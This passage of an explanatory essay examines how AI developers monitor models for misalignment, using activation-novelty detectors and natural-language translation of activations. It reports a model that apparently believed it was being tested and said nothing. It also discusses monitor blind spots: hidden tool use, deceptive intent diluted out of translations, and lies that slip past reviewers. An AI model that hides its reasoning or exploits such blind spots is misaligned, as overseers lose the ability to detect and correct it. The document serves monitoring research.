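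But 2% is close to the recall of MOOD's monitors on insecure code when they flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. A reviewer who read a random 1% of all conversations would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the hundred cases. The cases are also unlikely to be independent, since a detector that misses a failure once will probably miss others like it. And some failures can't be corrected afterward. ARC acknowledged that in high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or developers might not be able to tell what the right behavior would have been.

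### Learning from false alarms

Image benchmarks usually keep the detector fixed, but a developer who runs a detector can correct it. Feng and colleagues did this by adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data. The image record may therefore overstate how much trouble benign novelty would cause in practice, at least when the same kinds of novelty recur.

These corrections help with misses only indirectly. Adding normal examples tends to make similar inputs look less strange, so it doesn't raise the score of a harmful conversation that the detector has already missed. It does reduce false alarms, which might let the developer lower the threshold and catch more harm.

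It also requires the reviewer to judge correctly what is harmless. If 20 examples can teach a detector to accept Swahili, a similar number of overlooked lies might teach it to accept that kind of lie. Reviewers are most likely to overlook failures that resemble ordinary competent work, which are the failures at issue here. Careful review would reduce this risk, but it takes time, and a busy service will produce many alarms.

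### Translating activations into text

An alternative way to use activations is to translate them into text for a reader to interpret. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words.

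One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method of translation developed at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning then trains both to reduce the reconstruction error,

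‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where V writes the text and R reconstructs the activation. If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction should suffer.

Translating activations into text requires no examples of misbehavior, and a reader can object to what a translation says even if it isn't unusual. A Swahili joke should be translated as a joke, even if Swahili is rare in the reference data. If the translation of an ordinary-looking reply's activations mentioned a plan to hide an error, a reader could be alarmed even if those activations were not far from normal. This would avoid the main weakness of novelty scores, which is that they use strangeness as a proxy for harm.

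Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases, which they corroborated with other methods, in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate test, agents with access to the translations did better than baseline agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Both results are encouraging, but they come from investigations, where there is time to check a suspicious translation. A monitor has to work on a huge number of conversations, most of them harmless.

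The translations may also suffer from a form of dilution. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, does not explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted explanations. The reconstruction error adds up differences in every direction. If a model's intention to deceive accounts for 0.1% of the variation in its activations, leaving it out of the text raises the error by only about that much. A translation could then describe a conversation's topic and tone accurately but omit the intention to deceive that a monitor needs to detect.

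A language model that reads the evidence can also fail to judge it well. Feng and colleagues had one read MOOD's conversations and rate how well the assistant's behavior followed a set of written principles. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 14.7% of the hidden tool use, compared with 2.8% for the guard model, but its average over all the harmful sets was 18.2%, less than half the guard's. The comparison is indirect because this model read the conversations and not translated activations, but it suggests that putting the evidence into words is not enough if the reader can't judge it consistently.

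Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and says their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Developers could combine translation with novelty detection. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that many anomaly detectors can identify which part of the activations made an input look strange, and suggested using interpretability to decide whether the anomaly is bad. This check could remove many false alarms caused by harmless novelty. It would still miss behavior the detector never flagged, unless developers also translated a sample of the conversations that looked normal.
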